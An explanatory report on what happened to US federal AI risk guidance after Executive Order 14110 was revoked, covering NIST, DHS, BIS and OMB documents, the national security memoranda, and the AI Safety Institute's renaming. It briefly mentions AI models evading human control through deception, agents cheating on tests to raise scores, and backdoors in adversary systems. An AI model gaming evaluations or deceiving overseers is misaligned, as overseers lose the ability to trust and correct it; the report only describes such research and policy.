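# US federal AI risk guidance after the revocation of Executive Order 14110

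## What Executive Order 14110 asked for and what existed when it was revoked

Executive Order 14110 was the main statement of US federal policy on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) from 30 October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed it, until 20 January 2025, when President Donald Trump revoked it on returning to office. The order, published by the White House as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), instructed federal agencies to write guidelines, assess risks, propose rules and report back, mostly by fixed dates. *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, counts over 100 requirements in the order. Many of them concerned workers, civil rights, visas and the government's own use of AI. The provisions on dangerous capabilities are in section 4 and depend on a definition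 in section 3.

Congress had passed no general AI law. Six months after the signing, Axios' *AI executive order hits 6-month mark* (2024) described the order as what was driving US AI regulation while Congress moved much more slowly.

### Orders, rules and guidance

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. Its authority comes from the Constitution and from powers that Congress has given the president by statute. A president can therefore tell a department what to do, but needs a statute to put a duty on a private company. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for the national defense, to get reports from AI developers. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for the order's provisions on cloud computing providers. The order did not bind independent regulatory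 agencies, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which the president controls less directly than departments. Section 3(a) excludes them from the definition of "agency", and later sections only encourage them to participate.

A rule, unlike an order, can bind the public directly. The agency normally publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, takes comments, and then publishes a final version. Until that last step nobody has to obey it. Guidance recommends practices and binds nobody by itself: a company may follow it, adapt it or ignore it. Agencies often issue guidance first as a public draft, which they have not yet adopted and may rewrite after comments. (Washington also uses the word more loosely. GAO files memoranda from the White House budget office under "guidance", and agencies do have to follow those.)

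The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wrote much of the guidance the order asked for. NIST is the measurement and standards agency inside the Department of Commerce, and it does not regulate AI companies. It had already published the AI Risk Management Framework, a general method for finding and managing the risks of AI systems, and much of the order builds on it. DHS oversees the protection of critical infrastructure such as power, water and transport, and has an office for countering weapons of mass destruction.

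### What the risk provisions required

Section 3(k) in the White House text defines a "dual-use foundation model". The developer must have trained the model on broad data, and the model generally learns by self-supervision, meaning from raw data without human labels. It has at least tens of billions of parameters and works across a wide range of contexts. It also performs at a high level, or would after easy modification, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples of such tasks:

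- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws;
- evading human control through deception or obfuscation.

Safeguards do not take a model out of the definition. If the capability is there underneath, the model counts.

Deciding whether a model "substantially" lowers a barrier, unlike counting its parameters, requires testing, and in 2023 no agreed test existed. Section 4.1 was meant to fill that gap. It gave NIST 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to write a generative AI companion to its Risk Management Framework and another companion to its guide on secure software development, and to start an initiative on benchmarks for harmful capabilities. NIST also had to establish guidelines for red-teaming, the structured and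 usually adversarial search for flaws in a system, and for assessing and managing the safety of dual-use foundation models. The red-teaming task excluded AI inside national security systems. The Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, had the same 270 days to plan its own evaluation tools and testbeds. These had to cover nuclear, biological, chemical, infrastructure and energy threats, and be able to assess systems somewhat more advanced than the current ones.

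Section 4.2 gave Commerce 90 days to require developers of potential dual-use foundation models to report their training plans, who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how they protected those weights, and how the models performed in red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST". Until NIST produced that guidance, companies had to report any testing they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

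The order also told Commerce to define which models and computing clusters the duty covered, and set interim computing thresholds until it did. A model counted if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it learned mainly from biological sequence data. A cluster counted if its machines shared one datacenter, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At that theoretical speed, a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days. The thresholds use the size of a training run, which a company knows in advance, as a proxy for the model's unknown danger. Separately, the order told Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report foreign customers training large models and to have their foreign resellers check customers' identities.

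Section 4.3 covered critical infrastructure. Agencies responsible for each sector had 90 days to send DHS an assessment of the risks AI posed to it, and had to submit a new assessment at least once a year. The Treasury had 150 days to publish best practices for banks on AI-related cybersecurity. DHS had 180 days to incorporate the NIST framework into safety guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators. Within 240 days of those guidelines, senior White House officials had to coordinate steps to make them, or appropriate parts of them, mandatory.

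Section 4.4 dealt with CBRN threats, especially biological weapons. DHS had to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop such weapons and report to the president, with recommendations for regulating or overseeing the models concerned. The Pentagon had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body. The rest of the section dealt with DNA synthesis. Commercial suppliers make DNA and other nucleic acids to order, and the worry was that AI could help a customer design something dangerous and then buy it from them. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had to write a framework for screening both orders and customers. Agencies that fund life-sciences research would then require their grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed it.

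Three of these provisions had a second stage that would give force to voluntary guidance. NIST's test guidance would gain it through the company reports, the DHS guidelines through regulation, and the screening framework through grant money.

### What existed on 20 January 2025

The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), published on the order's first anniversary, announced that agencies had completed every action due in the first year, more than one hundred in all, on schedule. That is true if "completed" is read loosely. Section 4.1 told NIST to *establish* guidelines by July 2024, but the list of finished tasks in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) includes the release of a first draft for comment.

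Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) kept a tracker that compared official claims about each provision with what outsiders could confirm. Its status entries stop in June 2024, but up to then they are a better guide than the official claims. The White House claimed that company reporting was fully implemented, while the tracker listed it as "in progress", partly because Commerce had not said which companies had to comply. Stanford's researchers found public evidence for only one of the nine agencies' infrastructure assessments, the Department of Energy's, though they acknowledged that the subject was too sensitive for much publicity.

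Commerce later resolved part of the first doubt. In a notice dated 11 September (Federal Register, 2024), its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that it had sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. The notice also proposed replacing the survey with quarterly reports. A company that dropped out of scope would still have had to file seven more quarterly reports affirming that nothing had changed. Comments closed on 11 October. A mid-November copy of the rule's entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, still listed it as unfinalized (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024), and it remained a proposal when Biden left office.

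NIST published its main output on the 270th day after the order. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* lists three final documents, one draft and test software called Dioptra. The draft, AI 800-1, came from the AI Safety Institute, a unit of NIST that Commerce had announced just after the order. It was the only one of the five that dealt mainly with deliberate misuse of the most capable models. The institute released a second version on 15 January 2025, five days before the revocation. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the institute had revised the draft after feedback from more than 70 experts and would take further comments until 15 March, after the change of administration.

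DHS (2024) announced its infrastructure guidelines and its CBRN report on 29 April 2024. Axios' *DHS* (2024) dates the public release of the CBRN report to June. Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) covers a later set of recommendations, which DHS developed with the advisory board that section 4.3 had created. NIST's *Carrying Out Executive Order 14110* (2024), a summary from October, describes the state of the DNA-screening standards.

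| Provision | Document or product | Author | Date | Status on 20 January 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | NIST | 26 July 2024 | Final guidance | NIST |
| 4.1 | Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models (SP 800-218A) | NIST | 26 July 2024 | Final guidance | NIST |
| 4.1 | Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models (AI 800-1) | AI Safety Institute | 26 July 2024; 15 January 2025 | Second public draft, open for comment | NIST |
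| 4.1 | Dioptra test software | NIST | 26 July 2024 | Available to download | NIST |
| 4.1 | AI testbeds and evaluation tools | Department of Energy | By July 2024 | In use | White House |
| 4.2 | Survey of AI developers | BIS | 26 January 2024 | Mandatory; one round | Federal Register |
| 4.2 | Quarterly reporting on models and clusters | BIS | 11 September 2024 | Proposed rule | Federal Register |
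| 4.2 | Cloud providers' reports and identity checks | BIS | 29 January 2024 | Proposed rule | Stanford HAI |
| 4.3 | Sector risk assessments | Nine agencies | January 2024 | With DHS; mostly unpublished | Stanford HAI |
| 4.3 | Report on AI-specific cybersecurity risks in finance | Treasury | 27 March 2024 | Final report | Stanford HAI |
| 4.3 | Safety and security guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators | DHS | April 2024 | Final guidance | DHS |
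| 4.3 | Roles and Responsibilities Framework | DHS and its advisory board | Late 2024 | Final guidance | Security Today |
| 4.4 | Report on AI and CBRN threats | DHS | April 2024; public in June | Final report | Axios |
| 4.4 | Study of AI and biosecurity | National Academies | Began in 2024 | Unfinished | Stanford HAI |
| 4.4 | Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening | OSTP | 29 April 2024 | Final; grant condition due in 2025 | White House |
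| 4.4 | Framework for testing how well screening works | DHS | By October 2024 | Initial version | White House |
| 4.4 | Technical standards for screening | NIST | Under way in October 2024 | Unfinished | NIST |

*Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), NIST's page on its tasks under the order as of that January, also lists the agency's final report on synthetic content (AI 100-4, November 2024), its final plan for international work on AI standards, and its draft on evaluating a privacy technique.

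The table lists many finished documents but very few legal requirements. Only the January 2024 survey had placed a legal duty on AI developers, and none of the second stages that would have made the guidance binding was complete. The DNA-screening requirement was not due to apply to grantees until 2025. Stanford HAI calculated that steps toward mandatory infrastructure guidelines were due by 22 December 2024, 29 days before the change of government, which was far too little time to propose a new rule and take public comment on it.

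The link between company reports and NIST's test guidance had weakened even earlier. When BIS restated the reporting duty in its September proposal, it dropped the reference to NIST guidance and used the order's interim list of test subjects instead, perhaps because NIST had only a draft. The proposed rule on dangerous models therefore did not rely on the document that NIST, an agency in the same department, was writing for that purpose.

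### What a baseline needs

A baseline is a document that others use as a shared, fixed reference when they assess risk or write rules. The DHS report on CBRN threats gives one reason to want one. Developers had set up their own evaluations and red-teaming, but their approaches varied, according to a summary of the report by Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. If two companies use different tests and both call their models low-risk for biological misuse, an outside evaluator cannot compare their claims.

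An industry group could write a common method, but a government has some advantages. It does not compete with the companies it advises, and its weapons laboratories hold knowledge about nuclear threats that no AI company can gather for itself. Companies also expect voluntary government guidance to turn into obligations. One adviser, interviewed a year after the order by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, tells clients to assume that regulators will judge them in a couple of years by standards that do not exist yet. The adviser also tells them to assume that what the government first writes for itself will carry over into regulation.

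An aviation safety proposal that ends on the Federal Register page where the BIS proposal begins is a simple example of a working baseline. It incorporates two European directives by reference, which means it adopts them by naming them instead of repeating their text. The Federal Aviation Administration identifies one as number 2024-0046, dated 19 February 2024, and says where anyone can read a copy. If the European regulator issues a new version, the American rule still refers to the old one until someone amends it. For this to work, the text has to be final, have a number and a date, and stay available.

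AI 800-1 did not meet the first of those conditions in January 2025, because it had gone through two versions in six months and a third was likely. The finished NIST documents met it, although NIST also invited comments on them for possible future revision.

Fixed text is of little use if evaluators cannot apply it consistently. SIIA, a software industry trade association, made this point about the first draft of AI 800-1. It asked the institute to acknowledge that the measurement of misuse risk was still limited, to give technical guidance where it existed, and to label the other practices "aspirational". SIIA has an interest in softer guidance, but its criticism is valid because two evaluators can both follow a recommendation that lacks a method and still reach different answers.

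Whether a document can be relied on also depends on who issued it. Aviation regulators can cite one another's directives because they expect the issuing body to be maintaining the same series next year, for roughly the same purpose. The documents in the table came from agencies acting on one president's instructions, which the next president withdrew. For each document, we need to establish whether the text survived, in what form, and whether a developer, an evaluator or a legislature could cite it by number and date and rely on it for years.

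## What revoking an executive order does to documents written under it

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI, on 20 January 2025 by signing Executive Order 14148, which lists it as item (ggg) (Federal Register, 2025). A follow-up order, the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, puts the total on that list at 78 orders and memoranda. Trump's stated reasons for the revocations concern diversity programs, border policy and climate policy, not AI.

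Revoking the order cancelled Biden's instructions to agencies, but not the guidelines, reports, memoranda and proposed rules that agencies had already written. Trump handled those through reviews.

### The two January orders

Section 3 of Executive Order 14148 required agencies to act immediately only on diversity programs. It directed the heads of the White House's domestic policy and economic councils to review all government actions taken under the revoked orders and to "rescind, replace, or amend such actions as appropriate". It also directed the national security adviser to review every national security memorandum issued under Biden and to recommend by 6 March which ones to cancel.

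Three days later Trump ordered a second review, for AI alone. The Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains the text of Executive Order 14179. Section 2 sets a new policy in one sentence: the United States will "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Section 5(a) then measures Biden-era work against that sentence, in four steps:

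1. The president's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser review all policies, directives, regulations, orders and other actions taken under Executive Order 14110.
2. With the agencies concerned, they identify any that "are or may be inconsistent with, or present obstacles to" the new policy.
3. The heads of agencies suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law".
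4. If an agency cannot finish at once, it grants every exemption that the existing text allows until it can.

The test in step 2 is loose. An action only has to be one that "may be inconsistent" with the policy, and because the policy is one sentence long, officials have to decide what counts as an obstacle. But an action that nobody flags stays as it was, which accounts of the order often miss. A photo caption in Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), published by the Arms Control Association, says Trump told officials to terminate all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced models. Trump's own wording in section 1, that the order "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", encourages that reading. The later sections order a plan, a review and the revision of two memoranda, without revoking anything.

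### Whether the review produced a public result

Section 5 sets no deadline for the review and requires no report. The White House does not appear to have published a list of the actions it examined or of those it found inconsistent. Outsiders have had to infer the results from what individual agencies did.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is the closest thing to a published result of the review. Trump ordered the plan under section 4, which concerns future policy, though IAPP's *AI in Every Home* treats it as the outcome of the review and describes it as advisory. The plan, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), cites the revocation of Biden's order as a step already taken, then recommends asking businesses and the public which current federal regulations hinder AI. The White House science office asked that question in September 2025, according to the Wilson Center's *America’s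 AI Action Plan After One Year*. The question covers federal regulations of every date and origin, so it cannot substitute for a judgment on the work done under Biden's order. It also came eight months after Trump had called for an immediate review.

People who depended on that work did not know whether it still applied. Biden's order had led to more generous visa policies for AI specialists, and the American Immigration Lawyers Association told its members that it was unclear whether the new order would end those policies.

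GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 94 AI requirements that applied across the federal government in July 2025. They came from five laws, six executive orders and three Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memoranda. Executive Order 14110, whose requirements the report also counted, was not among these sources. Officials at OMB and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) declined to meet the auditors, although OSTP sent written comments.

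Presidents can revoke their predecessors' executive orders but do not always do so. Two of the six orders, Executive Order 13859 (2019) and Executive Order 13960 (2020), date from Trump's first term and were still producing requirements in 2025, although President Biden could have revoked them during his four years in office. One of the three memoranda, on how agencies should regulate AI applications, is also from Trump's first term.

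GAO's list covers requirements for agencies, not voluntary guidance for companies, so a NIST guideline's absence from the list is not evidence that NIST withdrew it.

### Why a document can outlast the instruction to write it

An executive order and anything an agency writes under it need a basis in statute or the Constitution. A president can direct an agency to use its existing powers, but cannot give it a power that neither Congress nor the Constitution provides. NIST could already publish guidelines before Executive Order 14110 was issued in October 2023, and kept that authority when the order was revoked in January 2025. Both of Trump's January orders include a standard clause that preserves "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency".

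Revoking an executive order ends the obligations it created. Under Executive Order 14110, for example, nine agencies had to give DHS yearly sector risk assessments. After the order was revoked on 20 January 2025, they no longer had to write the next set, though they could have done so voluntarily. The assessments DHS already had did not become void or disappear.

How easily a new president can remove an existing document depends on its type. According to a 2016 Congressional Research Service analysis, written for Trump's first transition and quoted in FAS's *What Can President Trump “Undo”?*, a president can immediately cancel a predecessor's orders and direct agencies to withdraw discretionary guidance. Repealing a final rule takes far longer because the agency must follow set procedures. Guidance is therefore easier to withdraw than a final rule, but it stays in effect until someone decides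 to withdraw it.

When a president revokes an executive order, the procurement regulations that implemented it may still be in place, and its clauses may still be in signed contracts. Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Rescinds 78 Executive Orders and Presidential Memorandums* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, warned that nobody would fully know the effect of the revocations until agencies acted, and that in some past cases agencies had taken months or years to do so. It advised federal contractors to ask their contracting officers how to proceed.

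Congress can adopt an order's content as law, or authorize after the fact what a president has done. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* gives the example of a naval oil reserve in Alaska that President Harding created by executive order in 1923. The state later argued that Harding had no authority to include land under water. The Supreme Court held that Congress had ratified the order by acknowledging the reserve in the Alaska Statehood Act. If Congress had written the reporting duties of Executive Order 14110 into a statute, Trump could not have removed them by revoking the order.

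After the revocation, each document's survival depended on whether it had another legal basis and whether anyone in the new administration wanted it. Agencies kept some documents and provisions and replaced others. Some are frozen, meaning that nobody has finished or withdrawn them. Some provisions lapsed because they existed only in the text of the order.

### Kept: guidance that NIST has a statutory task to write

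The Generative AI Profile, for example, stayed in place. Biden's order directed NIST to write it as a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework. Congress called for that framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which added section 278h-1 to title 15 of the US Code. According to NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*, the Act directs the agency to develop a framework for reducing the risks of AI systems and to support technical standards and guidelines for trustworthy AI. GAO lists developing and updating the framework among the duties still in effect in July 2025. Neither of the January orders withdrew the profile, and NIST could leave it in force without permission.

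NIST created that page on 21 January 2025, the day after the revocation. The version of 27 March 2026 lists acts of Congress first. It still includes Executive Order 14110, marked "Rescinded 1/20/2025", with a summary of the work the order called for on generative AI, secure software, synthetic content, international standards and testing environments. Much of this has a counterpart in statute. For instance, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 directs NIST to establish testbeds for trustworthy AI and to publish best practices for AI and data science.

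The statutory tasks listed on the page do not include guidance on the deliberate misuse of highly capable models. NIST can write such guidance because Congress has told it to support guidelines for "safe and trustworthy AI systems", which plausibly covers misuse. But Congress has not required it, and the term "dual-use foundation model" comes from Biden's order. NIST AI 800-1, the draft on misuse, therefore had weaker protection from the revocation than the Generative AI Profile, though NIST published both on the same day.

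Even when a statute requires an agency to produce a document, the agency can change its wording. Congress told NIST to develop a risk framework and keep it up to date, which leaves NIST free to revise the text, and the 2025 Action Plan recommended that it do so.

Text that Congress wrote is much harder to change. The 2020 Act also defined artificial intelligence, in section 9401(3) of the same title, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. In Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, a copy of the statute with its official notes, the notes that used to reproduce Biden's order in full now record its revocation in one sentence, while the definition is unchanged. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on company reporting adopted that definition by citing its section number. Trump did the same in Executive Order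 14179 and again in a national security memorandum in June 2026. Both administrations could use the definition, despite disagreeing about most of AI policy, because neither had written it.

### Replaced: the budget office's memoranda

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had issued two memoranda that agencies had to follow. M-24-10, from March 2024, told them how to govern their own use of AI and manage its risks. M-24-18, from September 2024, covered how they bought it. In Executive Order 14179, Trump singled out only these two documents for revision. Section 5(b) gave OMB 60 days, until 24 March 2025, to revise them "as necessary" to fit the new policy.

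OMB missed that date and issued two new memoranda in April. According to GAO, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, replaced M-24-10, and M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, replaced M-24-18. An agency policy or contract that cites M-24-10 by number now refers to a superseded document, and someone has to decide whether it should follow M-25-21 instead.

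Trump could not simply have abolished this kind of guidance, because three acts of Congress deal with how the government uses AI and two of them require OMB to keep writing about it:

- The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to update its memorandum on agencies' use of AI by 3 April 2027 and every two years after that until 2037. The memorandum has to recommend ways to remove barriers to AI use. It must also identify best practices for addressing discriminatory effects on groups that civil rights law protects.
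- The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires OMB to make sure that AI contracts protect privacy and government data, settle who owns that data, and address the security of training data and algorithms. OMB has to update these arrangements at least every two years. The Act also has agencies keep inventories of their AI uses.
- The AI Training Act of 2022 requires a training program for federal staff who buy or manage AI, with content that includes the technology's risks.

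A statute can constrain a new president even on his own priorities. Trump put ending diversity programs first in Executive Order 14148, but a statute still requires his budget office to publish advice on discrimination by AI.

Much of the administrative structure also carried over. M-25-21 requires each agency to have a chief AI officer, as Biden's order did. Agencies had to adopt policies on generative AI and publish an AI strategy by 30 September 2025. OMB chairs a council of the chief AI officers, and the council's work includes putting the principles of Trump's 2020 order into practice. An agency that waives the memorandum's risk requirements must summarize and justify the decision as OMB instructs. Under M-25-22, OMB is to produce further "playbooks" on buying particular kinds of AI, such as biometric systems. Agencies had to start applying M-25-22's contracting guidance on 30 September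 2025.

M-25-21 was still current in June 2026, when Trump told officials to keep new rules for national security systems consistent with it to the extent appropriate.

The statutes still required OMB to issue guidance after the revocation, but OMB had previously missed their deadline. In December 2023, three years after the AI in Government Act, GAO reported that OMB had not issued the required guidance on acquiring and using AI, so agencies could not write the plans that had to be consistent with it. OMB issued M-24-10 in March 2024, five months after Biden's order made the subject a presidential priority.

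### Lapsed and frozen: reports from AI developers

The order's reporting duty for AI companies had a different kind of legal basis, the Defense Production Act, which authorizes the president to act but does not require him to. The Research Service illustrates this with Trump's order of April 2020, which used the Act to keep meat and poultry processors running during the pandemic. Biden used the Act for the survey that Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent to AI developers in January 2024. Trump inherited the same power but had no obligation to use it for that purpose.

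The order's interim computing thresholds, for example, lapsed when Trump revoked it. Commerce had never finished the technical conditions that were to replace them. The thresholds had force only through the order, so no agency had to act to end them.

The proposed rule that would have made reporting permanent is frozen. The text in AGORA differs from the order in several ways:

| | Executive Order 14110, interim terms | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
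|---|---|---|
| Training run, general | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Training run, biological data | More than 10²³ operations | No separate threshold |
| Computing cluster, network speed | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Computing cluster, capacity | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰ operations per second |
| Timing | "Ongoing basis" | Every quarter, for activities planned in the next six months |

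After a company gave notice, BIS would have sent it questions on the subjects listed in the order. The company would have had 30 days to answer and seven more to clarify an answer. The same requirements would have applied to universities and individuals that crossed a threshold.

The proposal's first lines cite the Defense Production Act, a 2012 executive order on defense resources, and Executive Order 14110 as its legal authority. *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes the proposal as resting mainly on the Act and Executive Order 14110. BIS copied the order's full definition of a dual-use foundation model into the rule, so the definition would have remained in effect after the order was revoked if the rule had become final. To finish the rule today, BIS would need to redraft the authority statement and any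 justification that relied on Biden's instructions. The Act would still support a rule of this kind.

According to the Congressional Research Service, a new administration has to go through the rulemaking process to change or repeal a final rule, but a new president may be able to stop an unfinished one immediately. BIS did not finalize its proposal in the little over three months between the close of comments and the change of government, so Trump's officials could keep it from taking effect by doing nothing. If the rule had been final, they would have had to propose a repeal, take comments and defend their reasons.

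The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seems to have neither finished nor formally abandoned its proposed AI reporting rule. An April 2026 copy of AGORA's entry still listed the rule as proposed, and BIS still had its announcement of the proposal online in September 2026. BIS does not appear to have published a notice of withdrawal. The *Regulatory Reform Report*, an official list of the deregulatory actions that agencies completed in fiscal year 2025, includes one BIS item, on firearms licenses, and nothing on AI reporting. That omission is only weak evidence that the proposal wasn't dropped, because an agency can drop a proposal without counting it as a completed action.

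### Replaced after sixteen months: the national security memorandum

Subsection 4.8 of Biden's order also called for a national security memorandum on AI, which only a president could issue. On 24 October 2024 Biden signed NSM-25, which the White House published as *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its first section, reproduced in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, states that the memorandum fulfills subsection 4.8. It then gives direction on using AI in government, especially in national security systems, while protecting human rights, civil liberties, privacy and safety.

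The revocation of Executive Order 14110 did not extend to NSM-25, which is not among the 78 items listed in Executive Order 14148. The memorandum did not depend on Biden's earlier order, because a president can direct the national security agencies on his own authority. But it was subject to the reviews required by both January orders. The national security adviser's recommendations were due by 6 March 2025, but the memorandum formally stayed in force for another fifteen months.

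In early June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 3(f) "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". The phrase "associated guidance" extends the cancellation to documents that agencies had written under NSM-25, whereas the one-line revocation of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 did not cancel the documents written under that order.

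The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says that NSM-25 was outdated and burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that NSPM-11 promises respect for constitutional rights but gives agencies little information on how to ensure it. Klare sees NSPM-11 and an executive order on AI security from the same week as a more cautious turn after a permissive first year. The text of NSPM-11 gives both views some support. It calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and for testing to confirm this. On civil liberties, it makes commanders and agency heads accountable for complying with existing law, and leaves the detailed rules to policies that did not yet exist when Trump signed it.

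A governance policy for AI in national security systems and an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons were due within 90 days, in early September 2026. Standard methods for testing and evaluating AI were due within 120 days, in early October. The methods could help evaluators outside government, but the memorandum allows classified versions and calls for publication only "where appropriate". It also requires agencies to review their guidance every year and update it as the technology changes, so outside users will need to check each year whether any text they have is still current.

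## The institute behind the guidance and its two changes of name

The draft guidance on misuse came from a small unit of NIST that has had three names. The Commerce Department set it up in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it received a new list of tasks. Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In 2026 the unit also lost two directors, reportedly stopped publishing its tests of AI models, and came under closer White House direction.

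### The AI Safety Institute

Biden's order gave its testing tasks to Commerce and NIST but did not call for an institute, and neither did Congress. The Commerce Department created AISI on its own initiative, so the institute did not close when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. But a later secretary could rename it and give it new work without going to Congress.

Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* describes AISI as an office for understanding the risks of AI and advising on how to reduce them. In March 2024, its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, said it aimed to reduce the risks of models and mark AI-generated content so that people could recognize it. The institute also talked to allied governments about giving companies similar conditions across countries.

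AISI could not require companies to submit models for testing. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to work with it on safety evaluations of their major models. The institute and its British counterpart also jointly tested models before release. NIST's news archive still includes notices of those tests and of the second misuse draft. NIST has added a sentence above some of the old notices to explain that Lutnick re-established AISI as CAISI in June 2025.

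Agreements of this kind continued after the 2025 renaming. In a March 2026 briefing to its outside advisory committee, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's memoranda of understanding with the British institute, with the General Services Administration (GSA, the agency that buys for the rest of the government) and with frontier labs, apparently three of them. Under these memoranda, CAISI gets privileged access to models before and after release. It shares its results confidentially so that developers can improve their safeguards, and it is allowed to break the terms of service to attack a model and look for weaknesses. NIST did not name the labs, but OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely candidates for two of the three.

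Developers may be more willing to give early access if the results stay private, but outside evaluators and legislators then cannot see what the tests found unless CAISI publishes the results separately.

### What Lutnick dropped, kept and added

Lutnick announced the change on 3 June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) made CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research on commercial AI, and gave it six tasks:

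1. Develop guidelines and best practices for the security of AI systems with the rest of NIST, and help industry write voluntary standards.
2. Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security.
3. Assess the capabilities of US and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition.
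4. Look for security weaknesses and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden ways to trigger or control a system) and other covert behavior.
5. Coordinate evaluation methods and tests with the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, DHS, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies.
6. Represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and work for US dominance of international AI standards.

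For the second task, Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. All three were already in Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Lutnick did not name those two, perhaps because CAISI's evaluations are unclassified.

| Subject | Under Biden's order and AISI | CAISI's tasks, June 2025 |
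|---|---|---|
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | In the order's definition of dual-use models | Kept |
| Testing agreements with developers | Voluntary, with OpenAI and Anthropic | Kept, and extended to evaluators |
| Guidelines | On managing the risks of models | Kept, with the emphasis on security |
| Telling AI-generated content from real content | One of Kelly's stated aims | Not listed |
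| Models that evade human control | One of the order's three examples of danger | Not listed, except for covert behavior in adversaries' systems |
| Foreign models | Not one of Kelly's stated aims | Added |
| Other governments | Cooperation with allies | Added: opposing their regulation of US technology |

Loss of human control is the most important omission from Lutnick's list for the safety of the most advanced models. His wording ("such as") leaves CAISI free to study it, and CAISI has published research on how AI agents cheat on standardized tests to raise their scores, according to NIST's March 2026 briefing. But the list doesn't require anyone to examine whether American models deceive their developers, while CAISI must look for covert behavior in Chinese models.

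Lutnick justified the change by saying that censorship and regulation had been "used under the guise of national security" and that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". But AISI had issued no binding standards, and companies were free to ignore its misuse draft and refuse its testing agreements.

Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, read the change of one letter in the acronym as a shift from long-term risk reduction and public accountability toward innovation, speed and competition. The last two tasks on Lutnick's list and the new attention to adversaries support that reading. Testing of American models changed less. A week after the announcement, NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that CAISI would remain within the agency, and the center continued some of the same technical work.

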